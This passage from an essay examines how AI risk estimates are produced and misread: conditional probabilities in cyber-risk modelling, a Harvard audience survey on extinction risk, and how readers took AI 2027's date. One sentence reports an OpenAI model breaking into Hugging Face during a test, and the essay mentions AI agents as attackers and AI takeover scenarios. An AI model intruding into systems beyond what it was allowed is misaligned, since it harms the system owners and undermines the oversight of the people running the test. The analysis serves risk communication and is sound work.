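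Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking how likely each step is *given* that the earlier ones succeeded. In the example, the correct answers are 50%, 82% and 89%, whose product is about 36%. This works only if the experts remember to leave out attackers who failed an earlier step. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method also doesn't account for the extra people who may try because attacks are easier. If the low values in the table always occur together, as do the middle values and the high values, the average rises from about two extra attacks a year to about three.

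Experts also disagree, sometimes widely. If one expects 0.1 extra attacks a year and another expects 10, their average of about five matches neither view. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each round of the simulation from a single expert, so the final distribution keeps both views, which an official can see as two separate peaks. The disagreement can be useful because it shows which figure most needs further research. But an official choosing between strict and light safeguards may still need to decide which expert is right.

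Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to play five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. This is only moderately reassuring, because it doesn't show which group's estimates are more reliable.

The most serious objection is that nobody can model a scenario that nobody has thought of. Even the example categories in Murray and colleagues' paper allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, and analysts can study only a few. Murray and colleagues favour combinations with historical precedents because, they argue, new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. One of their examples of a new kind of attacker was an AI agent, a system that acts with little human direction. Within nine months, an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face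 during a test. The incident weakens the case for leaving out new kinds of attack, even for a single year, though it doesn't prove that they make up most of the risk.

Kaplan and Garrick's "anything else" category is a partial answer. Murray and colleagues could have included such a term for causes missing from their model, but they set it to zero to keep the calculation simple. Their totals therefore cover only the attacks they modelled. An official could easily mistake those totals for the whole risk, much as investors took the worst scenario in a document for the worst that could happen.

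Very large losses raise a similar problem. The experts estimate average damage, so their ranges reflect uncertainty about that average rather than how much damage varies between attacks. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion, the average is about $101 million, though no attack cost close to that amount. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total risk in such cases, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

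Despite these faults, predictions made in numbers are easier to check than those made in words. If a company predicts that AI will multiply cyber damage by ten and damage stays the same, it has good reason to look for the mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. Numbers also allow comparisons with other industries. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures of an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Neither the EU code nor California's law sets an equivalent figure, so an official who received a reliable estimate would still have to decide what to compare it with.

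### Whether professionals read risk better

The experiments described earlier give little evidence that officials and specialists are generally better than ordinary readers at avoiding these mistakes. Professional forecasters gave higher estimates when a forecast included a cause, and most gynaecologists misjudged what a positive mammogram meant. Both groups knew their subjects well, but these problems tested how they combined probabilities.

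Knowing the subject seems to help people notice wrong figures. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities. They had secretly falsified three of them, along with the reasons given, and he objected to all three. This was only one person, and he would have had much less to check if the probabilities had been given in words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers.

Murray and colleagues don't assume that experts are good with probabilities either. They give the experts forecasting advice and practice exercises, and bring in superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, to question the experts' reasoning. The AI Office could similarly have two people read each report, one who knows the technology and one who is used to checking probabilities.

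None of this shows how officials would act on an AI developer's report. A direct test would give regulators' staff the same invented report, varying only whether the risk is stated in words, as a number or as a range, then ask how likely they think the harm is and whether they would demand stronger safeguards. Comparing their answers with those of ordinary readers would show whether professional experience helps, and with which format.

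### An audience at Harvard

Direct evidence on how the public responds to information about AI risk comes from an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talked for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

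Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range in their calculations, so a few people near the middle moving up one range could raise the median by 20 points. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants didn't change their answer.

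Those who knew least about the subject changed their minds most.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about the arguments.) The fall among experts comes from just two people. The rest of the pattern is clearer, but the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard many new arguments might have realised how little she had known and rated her earlier knowledge lower than she would have an hour before.

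The question was also about a conditional probability, because it included the assumption that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who puts the risk at 70% on that assumption and at 10% if governments intervene, and who thinks the two cases equally likely, has an overall estimate of 40%. A newspaper that reported "audience sees 70% chance of extinction" would make the same mistake as people who treated RCP8.5 as the expected future.

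AI researchers gave a median of 5% in a 2023 survey that didn't include this assumption. They wrote down their own figures, while the Harvard audience chose from a list whose middle option was 40–60%. If partition dependence affects questions like this one, the list pulled some people towards 50%. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Because of these differences, the gap between 5% and 50% doesn't show that the public is ten times as worried as researchers.

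Kestin and Soares conclude that an event like this can change how people see the risk. Some influence is plausible, since little else could have happened to the audience in an hour. But they had no control group, such as people who answered the same questions twice and heard an unrelated talk in between, so the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from other effects of taking part. People may give a higher figure the second time because they have had longer to think, or because they feel that the speaker and the rest of the audience expect it. If a control group's figures had risen by 2 points, the event would account for about 4 of the 6 points.

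Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting explanation as it would be if both directions were equally likely, so chance is a poor explanation. But social pressure would also push most answers up, so statistical tests of these counts can't distinguish it from persuasion.

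The survey could also have missed people who weren't persuaded, since forty people answered only the first survey and some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced. No one surveyed the participants again weeks later, so the change may have faded soon after the event. Kestin and Soares acknowledge possible social pressure and the self-selected audience. They also had an interest in the event's success, as its moderator and speaker.

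Even a perfect control group could show only that the event changed people's estimates, not whether it made them more accurate. Hearing a 13-minute argument that a catastrophe could happen might improve the estimate of someone who had never considered it, or lead people to give too much weight to one vivid scenario. The experiment could also test understanding by asking participants to recall the condition about unimpeded development and explain the main counterarguments.

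### A scenario with a year in its title

Many people learn about AI risk through stories rather than survey questions. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass humans. Many people read the date in its title as a forecast. Its authors later added a note clarifying that, when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, but their median estimates were later.

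A year can be the most likely one and still be unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities:

| When human-level AI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | 100% |

A forecast can name 2027 as the most likely year for an event while giving that year only a 20% chance and having a median of 2030. Someone who hears only "our most likely year is 2027" may plan for the wrong date, then dismiss the forecaster in 2028 if the event hasn't happened. A full scenario that places the event in 2027 is less likely than 20%, because all its other events would have to happen too.

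The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts from many countries, describes a range of ways AI might develop instead of giving a single date, and it doesn't say how probable each one is. This makes it harder to mistake one story for the forecast. But if people treat the range as they treated other lists and ranges, some will consider every path equally likely and others will settle on the middle one. Readers who misunderstood *AI 2027* could be shown its authors' own probabilities, but an official who asks which of the safety report's paths to prepare for first has no such figures to consult.
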